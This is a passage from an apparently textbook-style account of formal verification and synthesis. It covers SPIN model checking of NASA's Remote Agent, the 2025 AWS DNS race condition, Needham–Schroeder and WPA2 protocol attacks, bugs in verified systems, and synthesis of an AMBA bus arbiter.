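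A nested depth-first search looks for both parts. The outer search finds the accepting pairs that are reachable from the start. From each one, an inner search looks for a path back to that pair. If it finds one, the path from the start to the pair and the path back form the counterexample. The method may visit every state twice but stores it only once, with 2 bits of bookkeeping instead of the 64 needed by the classical algorithm for finding cycles, which matters when a search stores millions of states.

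In the smaller example of the robot at the door, the negation of "eventually deliver" is G ¬delivered. Its automaton has a single accepting state, where it stays as long as the parcel is undelivered. In the between-turns model, the outer search starts at "hall, closed" and the inner search returns there in one step, which gives a counterexample where the robot waits forever.

Holzmann also explains why searching for a violation can require a smaller graph than proving directly that every path of the system is permitted. The direct proof needs a graph at least as large as the system and the automaton added together. A search for a path that the system shares with the negated formula may need a far smaller one, and in the best case the combined graph is empty because the system never begins to behave in the forbidden way. SPIN also builds the graph as it searches, so it can stop at the first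 counterexample, and it uses partial-order reduction to keep the graph small.

### Twelve weeks of modeling, one week of checking

Remote Agent was written in LISP, which SPIN cannot read. In April and May 1997 the Ames group reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand to a PROMELA model of 500 lines. They left out most of what did not affect the lock table and limited the number of tasks and properties. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. Most of that week can't have been computing time, since SPIN took between half a second and 20 seconds to explore the 3,000 to 200,000 states in each version of the model.

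The check found five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The release error occurred when the daemon interrupted a task that was releasing a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not the lines that released the lock.

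One of the abort errors was a missed signal. Each event, such as a change in the database, adds one to a counter. On every round the daemon first compares the lock table with the database. It then tests whether the event total has changed since it last noted it. If the total has changed, the daemon notes the new value and goes round again, and otherwise it goes to sleep until the next event. The programmers had put in the counters because they knew that events could arrive while the daemon was busy. SPIN found the one moment when the counters don't help. The totals in this trace are for illustration:

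| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Event total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the table and database consistent | | 7 |
| 2 | tests the total against its note: 7 = 7, so it will sleep | | 7 |
| 3 | | a property breaks and the database sends a signal | 8 |
| 4 | goes to sleep | | 8 |

A signal wakes only processes that are already asleep. The daemon is still awake at step 3, so the signal has no effect, and by step 4 the daemon can no longer recheck the counter. Unless some other event wakes it, the tasks keep relying on a property that no longer holds. The group suggested putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, which is code that the scheduler may not interrupt. According to Havelund and colleagues, Remote Agent's programmers thought that testing would probably not have found these errors.

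### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 on a Monday morning, Pacific time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that it planned, photographed asteroids, replanned around a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 the next morning, the team realized that Remote Agent had not ended the engine's thrust when it should have. The plan had stopped advancing, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect data, stopped the experiment, and found the cause that afternoon.

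Two threads, which are parts of a program that the computer schedules separately, were each waiting for an event from the other. The first thread ran a loop much like the daemon's. It tested whether a new event had arrived, waited if none had, and then sent a signal to the second thread. In flight, the event arrived between the test and the wait. The first thread therefore missed the event and kept waiting, so it never sent the signal. The second thread needed that signal to continue, so it never produced another event.

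More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed this. Nayak and colleagues add that the same race between threads had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing the failure. Even 3,000 clean runs would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in a thousand under the conditions on the test computers. The order in which threads run depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, and testers did not control it. A model checker tries every possible order, however rare.

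The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because a hasty change had its own risks and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. On Friday the unpatched program ran a shorter, six-hour scenario and completed the remaining 30 percent of the experiment's objectives.

### A weekend with Java PathFinder

The Ames group heard about the failure and offered to help. On the Friday, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group split in two. One half read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to the other half on Saturday afternoon without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second half had an abstract model in Java, and the checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

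The group used Java PathFinder, a translator from Java to PROMELA that they had built after the laborious modeling of 1997, and then ran the search in SPIN. They still had to turn the LISP into Java by hand, but there was so little code that the abstraction took only about two hours.

The weekend test was only partly blind. The group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and people in both halves of the group recognized the pattern from 1997. Havelund and colleagues present the test as using a model checker to answer a focused question. That seems right, because the group suspected an error from reading the code, and the checker confirmed it with a specific sequence of steps.

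### What the 1997 check left out

The 1997 check explored every order in which a small number of tasks and the daemon could act on the lock table. All the errors it found in the model were also errors in the LISP code, so the abstraction produced no false alarms.

Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that the simplified model would still contain the program's errors, and they acknowledge that they may have lost some. For example, an error that occurs only with more tasks than the model contained would be missed, just as the cache-protocol errors that appear only above a certain number of nodes would be missed in a smaller model.

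To limit the number of states, the group let the event counter in its 1999 Java model run from 0 to 2 and then start again. Three new events look the same as none, so a task in the model may go to sleep when the real task would detect a change. The group later built a tool that removes the counters and keeps only yes-or-no facts, such as whether a task's recorded count equals the current one. When the tool cannot determine a fact's new value, it allows both values, so the result is an over-approximation. An automatic prover justifies each replacement.

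A better abstraction in 1997 would not have caught the error that occurred in flight, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The Ames group aimed to evaluate the technology and did not have the resources to model the whole executive. Still, the earlier counterexample showed a pattern that anyone could have looked for in new code, in which a test is followed by a wait and nothing prevents an event in between. The group recognized the pattern quickly when they read the code in 1999.

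They also did not model the planner, Livingstone or the link to the rest of the flight software. During Friday's run, a message about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch proved harmless. The developers had known that lost messages could cause trouble but had decided that a fix was outside the experiment's scope.

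The team relied on tests for the planner, which might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario. They worked out by hand the 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between those times. The tests revealed two new bugs, and the team estimated that the planner would still fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of start times. Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had focused their testing on the models of the spacecraft and had tested the general-purpose programs that used those models too little. They recommended formal methods for programs like the executive.

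### DNS plans at Amazon

A similar race caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software that keeps those entries up to date. A component called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three DNS Enactors, in separate locations, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one of them fails.

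Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then fell far behind. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting very old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one because its check was out of date. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now active, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the northern Virginia region.

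This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers restored the entries manually by 2:25 a.m. Problems in other services lasted into the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had a fix. As in Remote Agent, a process tested a condition, something else changed it, and the process then acted on the old result.

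AWS already made heavy use of formal methods. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes its use of TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and P, in which engineers describe a design as state machines that exchange messages. Teams working on storage, computing and databases, including DynamoDB, use P to check their designs. When engineers changed the design of the S3 storage service so that a read always returns the latest write, they used P to find several errors early in development.

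None of this work covered the DNS automation. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team told an AWS conference in 2025 that "we didn't have a formal model for this system", although the team had many models of other parts. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* has a transcript of the talk. After the outage, the team built a TLA+ model with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had drifted from it over the years through small changes, some of which had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a model check at design time would not have caught the error, which was introduced later.

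Howard's team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences it reported were deliberate simplifications, such as a fixed queue of plans in the model where the real Planner keeps producing new ones, but others explained the race. The team corrected the code, repeated the comparison, and had the new version running in every region by 28 October. Howard called the comparison "game changing", but stressed that people still had to judge which differences mattered. An AI system can miss differences, so its comparison does not prove that the model and the code agree.

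People outside Amazon reproduced the race condition within weeks. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, wrote a SPIN model with one Planner and two Enactors, based on Amazon's published account. SPIN stored 23,201 states and found a run in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4, the slower one overwrites it with plan 3, and the faster one's clean-up deletes plan 3. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight and had to guess at details of the real system.

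Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started from ChatGPT's TLA+ translation of Younas's model. The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single step, so no race was possible and a checker would have passed the design. When Demirbas split the work into three steps (receive the plan, apply it, clean up), the race appeared. The Ames group could have missed the daemon error in the same way, by writing the daemon's test and wait as one step.

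In 2023, AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks the logs of a running system to see whether the recorded behavior is among the behaviors that the P model allows. This can expose code that has drifted from its design. But PObserve examines only runs that have happened, so it might not have detected a problem in the DNS automation until an Enactor fell far enough behind.

The outage also included a failure that neither a race check nor a log check is designed to find. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds leases on them that it has to renew every few minutes, and it lost many of these leases while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that they expired before the software could finish. It fell further behind until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines. This matches what Brooker and Desai call a metastable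 failure, in which a system stays stuck after the original problem is gone. They write that such behavior does not fit neatly into safety and liveness properties, and that AWS increasingly studies it by simulation.

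## Needham–Schroeder and WPA2: how the modeled attacker decides the verdict

A security protocol is a policy that tells each participant what message to send first, how to answer each message, and when to break off the exchange. Its environment is the network and anyone who can tamper with it. The races in Remote Agent and in Amazon's DNS software needed unlucky timing, but an attacker can delay, reorder and repeat messages on purpose. To check a protocol, we have to decide what the attacker can do, and that decision can change whether the protocol passes.

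Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed a protocol that lets two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. Each party has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a secret key that decrypts it. They also use nonces, which are random numbers made for a single run. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three remain:

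| Message | Contents | Encrypted with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice → Bob | Na (Alice's nonce), "Alice" | Bob's public key |
| 2. Bob → Alice | Na, Nb (Bob's nonce) | Alice's public key |
| 3. Alice → Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob sent it. Bob concludes the same about Alice when Nb comes back. Needham and Schroeder warned that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that everyday use would probably not reveal, and they asked for techniques to verify such protocols.

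### A proof about trustworthy participants

Needham later helped to develop such a technique. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Burrows, Abadi and Needham worked out what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. One of their principles is that if you believe only you and Joe know a secret, you should believe that any encrypted message containing it comes from Joe. They concluded that Alice and Bob finish the public-key protocol with two shared secrets, Na and Nb, which they can use to prove the origin of later messages. The weakness they reported was that neither party can tell whether the public key the server supplies is current or a replay of an old one. Timestamps would fix this.

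The proof assumes, among other things, that the nonce Bob makes for Alice is a secret between the two of them. Burrows and colleagues also stated that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants. In 1990 Dan Nessett used their logic to "prove" the security of a protocol that distributes keys in an obviously unsafe way. Burrows and colleagues replied that the logic assumes participants do not divulge their keys.

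### Lowe's attack

Seventeen years after the protocol appeared, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how Charlie, a dishonest user of the network, can impersonate Alice. Charlie has a public key like everyone else, and the attack begins when Alice contacts him for some ordinary purpose.

| Step | Contents | Encrypted with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice → Charlie | Na, "Alice" | Charlie's public key |
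| 2. Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob | Na, "Alice" | Bob's public key |
| 3. Bob → Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 4. Charlie → Alice | the message from step 3, unchanged | Alice's public key |
| 5. Alice → Charlie | Nb | Charlie's public key |
| 6. Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

Charlie cannot read Bob's message in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice, who can. It looks like the reply she is expecting from Charlie, so she returns Nb to him, as the protocol requires. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can use the two nonces to make an order to transfer £1,000 to his own account appear to come from Alice.

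Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the encrypted part of message 2. When Charlie forwards it, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Charlie's, and stops.

Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed", as were other senior security researchers. The 1978 paper had assumed an intruder who controls the network, but it offered its protocols to "principals that choose to communicate securely", and Charlie is not one of those. Paulson concludes that the protocol is correct by its own design criteria. That seems right, though the assumption is a strong one. Bob is safe only if everyone Alice contacts is honest, even though he and Alice both follow the protocol throughout and he never knowingly deals with Charlie.

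### An attacker who can do anything on a list

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, had already described an attacker with Charlie's position. This attacker can obtain any message that passes through the network, and is also a legitimate user who can start conversations and whom others may contact. The encryption itself is unbreakable. Researchers usually define such an attacker by a fixed list of operations. Lowe's version has five rules:

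| If the attacker has | the attacker can produce |
|---|---|
| a message m that someone has sent | m |
| m and m′ | the two joined together, m.m′ |
| m.m′ | m and m′ separately |
| m and a key k | m encrypted with k, written {m}k |
| {m}k and the key that decrypts it | m |

The attacker may apply these rules in any order, as often as they like, and send the result to anyone under any name. The model includes every strategy these rules allow, even those the designers never thought of, so nobody has to guess the attacker's strategy. This approach suits protocols because the attacker can affect Alice and Bob only through messages, and they accept messages in only a few formats.

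Dolev and Yao could decide the security of simple protocols without a search. If the participants only encrypt and decrypt a secret text, it stays secret exactly when two conditions hold. The first message must include encryption with the public key of one of the two parties, and no participant's reply may apply decryption with their own secret key without also applying encryption with their own public key.

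One of their examples fails this test. Alice sends Eᴮ(M), and Bob confirms by returning Eᴬ(M). To do so he applies Dᴮ and then Eᴬ, with no Eᴮ. An attacker can therefore forward Eᴮ(M) under their own name, and Bob will send M back encrypted for the attacker. Adding the sender's name next to M before encrypting makes the protocol secure. Adding an extra layer of encryption around M then makes it breakable again, because the attacker can present an intercepted reply as their own secret and get Alice to decrypt the layers.

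An attacker this strong can also delete every message, so no protocol can guarantee that a run will finish. As Paulson notes, verification in this setting deals only with safe execution. It establishes safety properties but not liveness.

### Finding the attack with FDR

Lowe's three-page note of 1995 does not mention a model checker. His 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed that a checker could find the attack automatically. The checker, FDR, takes a description of a system and a specification, and tests whether the specification allows every sequence of events that the system can produce.

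Lowe's system contained Alice, Bob and an attacker, with one nonce each. Alice could start one run and Bob could answer one. The small number of keys and nonces kept the search finite. With three of each, the encrypted part of message 2 had only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions. The attacker's state consisted of the nonces they had learned and the encrypted messages they had stored but could not read.

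The specification for Bob's side allows "Bob commits to a session with Alice" only after "Alice begins a run with Bob". FDR returned a counterexample of eight events: a user asks Alice to contact the attacker, Alice begins that run, and the six steps in the table above follow. Bob can then commit, although Alice never began a run with him. The corresponding property for Alice's side held, so the attacker cannot make Alice commit to a session with Bob unless Bob has taken part. When Lowe added Bob's name to message 2, FDR found no attack on either side. Most of these tests took less than two minutes.

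A real network has many users, each taking part in many runs. As with Futurebus+, a person had to find the argument for extending the result from a small system to larger ones. Lowe proved by hand that any attack on the repaired protocol in a system of any size would also appear in the small one.

Suppose an attacker poses as Alice in a run with Bob. To complete the run, the attacker must return Nb, which Bob has encrypted for Alice together with Na and his own name. Lowe shows that an attacker who cannot decrypt this message can answer it only by replaying the encrypted part as message 2 of another run and learning Nb from what follows. Only Alice can decrypt it, so she must have started that other run. Because the message contains Bob's name, she will answer only if she believes she is talking to him. In that case she really is trying to reach Bob, so he is not deceived. In the original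 protocol, message 2 names nobody, so Alice would answer it even in a run with Charlie.

Attacks on Alice also need no more than two runs, which the small system already covers. Several attackers can achieve no more than one attacker can. If we replace all their names, keys and nonces with those of a single attacker, the attack still works, provided that honest participants treat every nonce alike.

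### Moves that are not on the list

Lowe's proof covers only attackers who keep to the five rules. Some ways of encrypting long messages, such as cipher block chaining, let an attacker without the key cut an encrypted message into shorter encrypted ones. None of the rules allows this, and Lowe states that the proof is not valid where it is possible. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the repaired protocol withstands arbitrary active attacks if implementers use standard encryption methods that are themselves provably secure.

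Paulson describes a more serious omission in his own verification of a protocol that could authenticate any number of participants together. To get around American export controls, the protocol combined keys with random-looking numbers by exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits, instead of encrypting them. Paulson had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, so he ignored it and verified what he regarded as the real protocol. The exclusive-or version was "absolutely broken", because any participant who cheated could obtain all the session keys distributed in that run.

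A list of the attacker's abilities can also include too much. Paulson complains of published "attacks" that put two nonces into a field meant for one, which cannot happen when fields have a fixed width. Such false alarms waste researchers' time, but they do not make a broken protocol look safe.

Some threats do not arrive as messages. In 1997 Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, told Paulson never to forget "Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail". Paulson considers these irrelevant to protocols, which is fair if the question is whether the protocol works, but someone who wants to know whether the money is safe has to consider them too.

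### WPA2 and the key installed twice

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to authenticate each other and agree on a fresh key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that for more than a decade, password guessing was the only known attack on the handshake. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure.

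Vanhoef and Frank Piessens nevertheless found a way to read traffic. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key, begins encrypting and sends the fourth message as confirmation. It numbers the packets it encrypts and must never use a number twice with the same key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third one again. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering. An attacker between the device and the access point can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

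Repeating a number is dangerous because the device combines each packet, bit by bit, with a stream s computed from the key and the packet number. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, two packets p₁ and p₂ with the same number become

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ s, so that c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a routine message with predictable contents, can work out p₂ without learning the key.

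Both proofs remained formally correct, because the key did stay secret and the proof for the encryption protocol applied only if packet numbers never repeated. But the handshake proof's model did not include the step where the device installs the key, so it could not represent a second installation. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* reports that models open to key reinstallation still satisfy every security property that the standard sets for the handshake.

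Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, found in 2018 that new variants of their attack got around them, and proposed stronger ones. It was hard to tell whether the stronger ones were enough, because the standard is more than 3,000 pages long and its mechanisms interact. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) therefore built a much wider model in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that there are none. The model includes the four-way handshake, the handshake for keys shared by a group of devices, a sleep mode and data encryption.

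They also added a rule that the attacker learns the key if a device uses the same key and packet number twice. This gives the attacker more than the calculation above, where the attacker reads a packet but does not get the key, so a proof under this rule also covers the milder case. The reinstallation attacks are possible in the model without the countermeasures, but Cremers and colleagues proved that adding them keeps the keys secret and ensures that the handshake authenticates both sides.

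The new rule came three years after the attack that showed the need for it. The designers of TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures web connections, tried to find attacks earlier by inviting researchers to analyze drafts before the design was final. A group that included Cremers used Tamarin to study a proposal that would let a server ask a client to authenticate late in a session. They found that a dishonest server could use a client's signature to impersonate that client to an honest server. The attack is much like Charlie's use of Alice, and the remedy was also similar, since it made the signature cover more information about the session.

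### Bugs in verified systems

A sound protocol can still have faulty implementations. Paulson proved a fairly abstract version of TLS correct, yet many implementations of TLS and its predecessor turned out to be broken. One response is to verify the running code as well as the design. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems verified this way with machine-checked proofs. Each is a distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network.

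Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or made them return incorrect results, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give. All 16 were at the boundaries of the verified code, in the specification, the auxiliary tools, or the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network.

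In a mailing-list message about the paper, Faria (2017) pointed out that the team had searched for bugs for more than eight months, including specifically in the distributed protocols themselves, and had found no protocol bugs. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

The verified code still relied on an operating system to send its packets and on a verification tool to check its proofs. A specification can also be too weak, for example by leaving open whether a repeated request may take effect twice. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT lecture notes on the paper, lists testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces (feeding them many random or malformed inputs) as ways to look for such errors.

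## The AMBA bus arbiter: generating a controller from its specification

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared bus next. Engineers usually design one by hand and then check it, as the Futurebus+ group checked a cache protocol. With reactive synthesis, the engineer writes only the specification, and a program builds the circuit from it.

The logician Alonzo Church posed this problem in 1957, asking for a procedure that takes a logical requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs and finds a circuit that satisfies it for every infinite sequence of inputs. Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* that Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and then the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the infinite record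 of play satisfies the requirement. If the system has a policy that wins whatever the environment does, it has one that needs only finite memory, and that policy can be built as the circuit Church wanted. A specification is called realizable if a winning policy exists.

### Removing the states where the environment can win

The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win against every allowed move of the environment. For a safety goal, Tripakis (2019), in *Controller and Program Synthesis*, computes it backwards from the bad states, which form the first losing set. The algorithm adds every state where the environment has a move into the losing set, and every state where all the system's moves lead there. It repeats this until the set stops growing, and the remaining states are the winning region.

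In the mid-move model of the robot at the door, the door can close while the robot is in the doorway. "Doorway, closed" is the bad state. "Doorway, open" is losing too, because the environment can close the door. "Hall, open" is not losing, because the robot can wait there instead of setting off. The algorithm stops with both hall states and both room states in the winning region.

When the model checker tested the robot's two-line policy in the same model, it removed the hall states as well, because that policy always sets off when the door is open. The two computations differ in one symbol. The checker solved Z = ¬hit ∧ AX Z, and the synthesizer solves

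Z = ¬hit ∧ CPre Z,

where CPre Z, the control predecessor of Z, contains a state if the robot has some action there whose possible outcomes all lie in Z. Any policy that always picks such an action is safe. Here that means staying in the hall forever, so a safety goal alone may produce a useless robot.

### Two clients and one bus

The standard small example is an arbiter with two clients. Client 1 sends a request r₁ and waits for a grant g₁, and client 2 does the same with r₂ and g₂. The specification has three parts:

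| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never two grants at once | G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) |
| Client 1's requests are eventually granted | G (r₁ → F g₁) |
| Client 2's requests are eventually granted | G (r₂ → F g₂) |

To satisfy the first line, we let the arbiter grant at most one client per step. For the other two, we record which clients have a request pending. Every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant exactly when client 1 has nothing pending at infinitely many steps. The arbiter can therefore aim for a step where client 1 has nothing pending, then for one where client 2 has nothing pending, and so on forever. One grant reaches the current aim from any state, so every state is winning.

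Finkbeiner points out that an even simpler solution is to ignore the requests and grant the bus to each client in turn. This is allowed because the specification doesn't require a client to request the bus before receiving it. A synthesizer can return any policy that satisfies the formulas, including one the engineer would have rejected.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety goal. Suppose the arbiter must grant each request either at once or in the next step. Each state now records which clients are still waiting from the last step. The arbiter has lost if two are still waiting, since it cannot grant both. With two clients, the arbiter can always avoid this. If client 1 is still waiting, the arbiter grants client 1, and at most client 2 has to wait for the next step.

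The arbiter cannot meet the same deadline with three clients. If client 1 is left over and the other two make requests, the arbiter has to grant client 1, so the other two are left over. If nobody is left over, all three may make requests at once, and two are again left over. The algorithm removes every state, so the specification is unrealizable. Allowing one more step makes it realizable, because three clients can then take turns.

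### Specifications that no policy can meet

Sometimes no policy can guarantee a specification, even though some course of events satisfies it. For example, G (g ↔ X r) requires the arbiter to give a grant exactly when the client will make a request at the next step. Many sequences of requests and grants satisfy this formula, so it is satisfiable. But the arbiter must choose g before the environment chooses the next r, so the environment can violate the formula by making a request only when the arbiter has not just given a grant. *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022) gives an even more demanding example, in which the first output must be on exactly when the input will be on at some time in the future.

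No controller could satisfy some other specifications, even if it knew the future inputs. In Piterman's example, an output must be off whenever the input is on, and must also come on some time after each such input. If the input stays on forever, no sequence of outputs satisfies both requirements.

Researchers at first missed the difference between satisfiable and realizable specifications. In *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) recalls that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each concluded that a temporal specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable. Their methods extracted a program from a model of the formula. For an arbiter, such a model fixes when the clients make requests as well as when they get grants, so the extracted program works only if the clients make their requests at those times.

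Deciding whether an LTL specification is realizable is much harder than deciding whether it is satisfiable, because realizability treats the environment as an adversary. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time needed to decide it for the hardest specifications grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about four billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

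The first exponential can come from translating the formula into an automaton, as in model checking. That automaton may guess, as SPIN's did when it moved to "alarm". In a game, a guess about the future would have to be right about moves the environment has not yet made. The synthesizer therefore replaces the automaton with one that never guesses. The new automaton has to keep track of all the possible guesses at once, which adds the second exponential.

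In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner proved that when components have separate information, no algorithm can decide for every specification whether suitable policies for them exist, even when there are only two components. Some cases are easy. For example, if two arbiters share a bus and each receives only its own client's requests, they can take turns by the clock. The proof, like Apt and Kozen's for systems of any size, makes the components simulate a computer.

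### A fragment that is cheap enough

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that people came to see synthesis as "hopelessly intractable" and that many practitioners never tried it. Their way around the problem was to restrict the form of the specification. The fragment they use is called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). Its main formula is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

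If every assumption p about the environment holds infinitely often, then every guarantee q must too. The engineer can also state how the environment and the controller may start and which steps each may take. Many other requirements can be put in this form with a small translation. For example, "every request is eventually granted" becomes "infinitely often, no request is pending".

Some requirements do not fit GR(1). For the door that can close mid-move, we had to assume that if the robot sets off infinitely often, the door stays open on infinitely many of those occasions. This has the form GF a → GF b, which GR(1) does not allow as an assumption.

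To solve a GR(1) game, the synthesizer nests three fixed points. For guarantee qⱼ, it computes

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [(qⱼ ∧ CPre Zⱼ₊₁) ∨ CPre Y ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ CPre X)],

where μ stands for a least fixed point, ν for a greatest one, and ⋁ᵢ for "or" over all the assumptions. After the last guarantee comes the first again, and an outer greatest fixed point ties the sets Z₁ to Zₙ together. The three parts in the square brackets cover three situations:

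- The guarantee holds now, and the system can go on to pursue the next one.
- The system can get one step closer to the guarantee.
- Some assumption is failing now, and the system can stay where it is for as long as that assumption keeps failing.

The robot in the between-turns model illustrates the third part. The guarantee is "delivered", and the assumption is that the door is open infinitely often. The synthesizer first finds the room states, then "doorway, open", then "hall, open". It adds "hall, closed" in the same round as "hall, open" because, if the robot waits there, the door either opens or stays closed forever. If it stays closed forever, the assumption fails and the robot is not required to deliver.

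With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the computation takes on the order of m·n·N² steps. Each step works on a whole set of states, stored as a binary decision diagram. The computation avoids the second exponential, but state-space explosion remains because N grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### From two masters to twelve

AMBA is a family of standards from the chip designer ARM for connecting the parts of a chip. Its Advanced High-Performance Bus (AHB) links up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, with up to 16 slaves, such as memories. A master starts each transfer and a slave responds. The arbiter decides which master gets the bus next, and must not interrupt certain transfers that a master has locked. The bus works like a pipeline, so one master may request the bus while another sends an address and a third transfers data.

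Bloem and colleagues wrote the arbiter's specification as four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. These are some of them, with simplified signal names:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assumption: the slave does not hold up the bus forever | GF ready |
| Guarantee: a new access starts only after the slave is ready | G (¬ready → X ¬start) |
| Guarantee: no master keeps asking forever without getting the bus | GF (¬requestᵢ ∨ master = i) |
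| Guarantee: if nobody is asking when the arbiter decides, it grants the bus to master 0 | G ((decide ∧ no requests) → X grant₀) |

Another guarantee forbids granting the bus to any other master that has not requested it, which rules out the arbiter that ignores requests. The standard does not require fairness between masters, but Bloem and colleagues added it because otherwise the arbiter would not have to serve any master. They left out the longest bursts of transfers and an optional feature that lets a slave split a transfer.

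Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Computing the winning region took a small part of this time. Most of it went into constructing a policy from the region, especially into reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small. Nine masters took longer than ten, and Bloem and colleagues do not know why.

The generated arbiter serves the masters in turn and worked without problems alongside hand-written masters and clients. Its size is much less satisfactory. For one master it is about the size of a hand-written circuit, but for ten it is about a hundred times larger. The hand-written circuit hardly grows as masters are added, because a designer knows that each one needs the same treatment. The generated circuit is also too complicated to modify by hand.

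The specification proved more useful than the circuit. It is short, and ARM's help desk quickly found errors in an early version. The synthesizer exposed other mistakes by reporting that the specification was unrealizable or by producing an arbiter that behaved nonsensically. Bloem and colleagues doubt that they would have reached a complete and consistent specification without the synthesizer. They still had trouble finding the causes of mistakes it exposed.

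Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) rewrote the specification in a more compact and complete form, which reduced both the synthesis time and the number of gates by about a factor of ten. In *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014), Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov avoided the growth with the number of masters by synthesizing a 14-state component that serves a single master, which took about an hour. Engineers can connect any number of copies in a ring, so one synthesis run covers every size of bus.

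### Assumptions that are too weak or too easy to defeat

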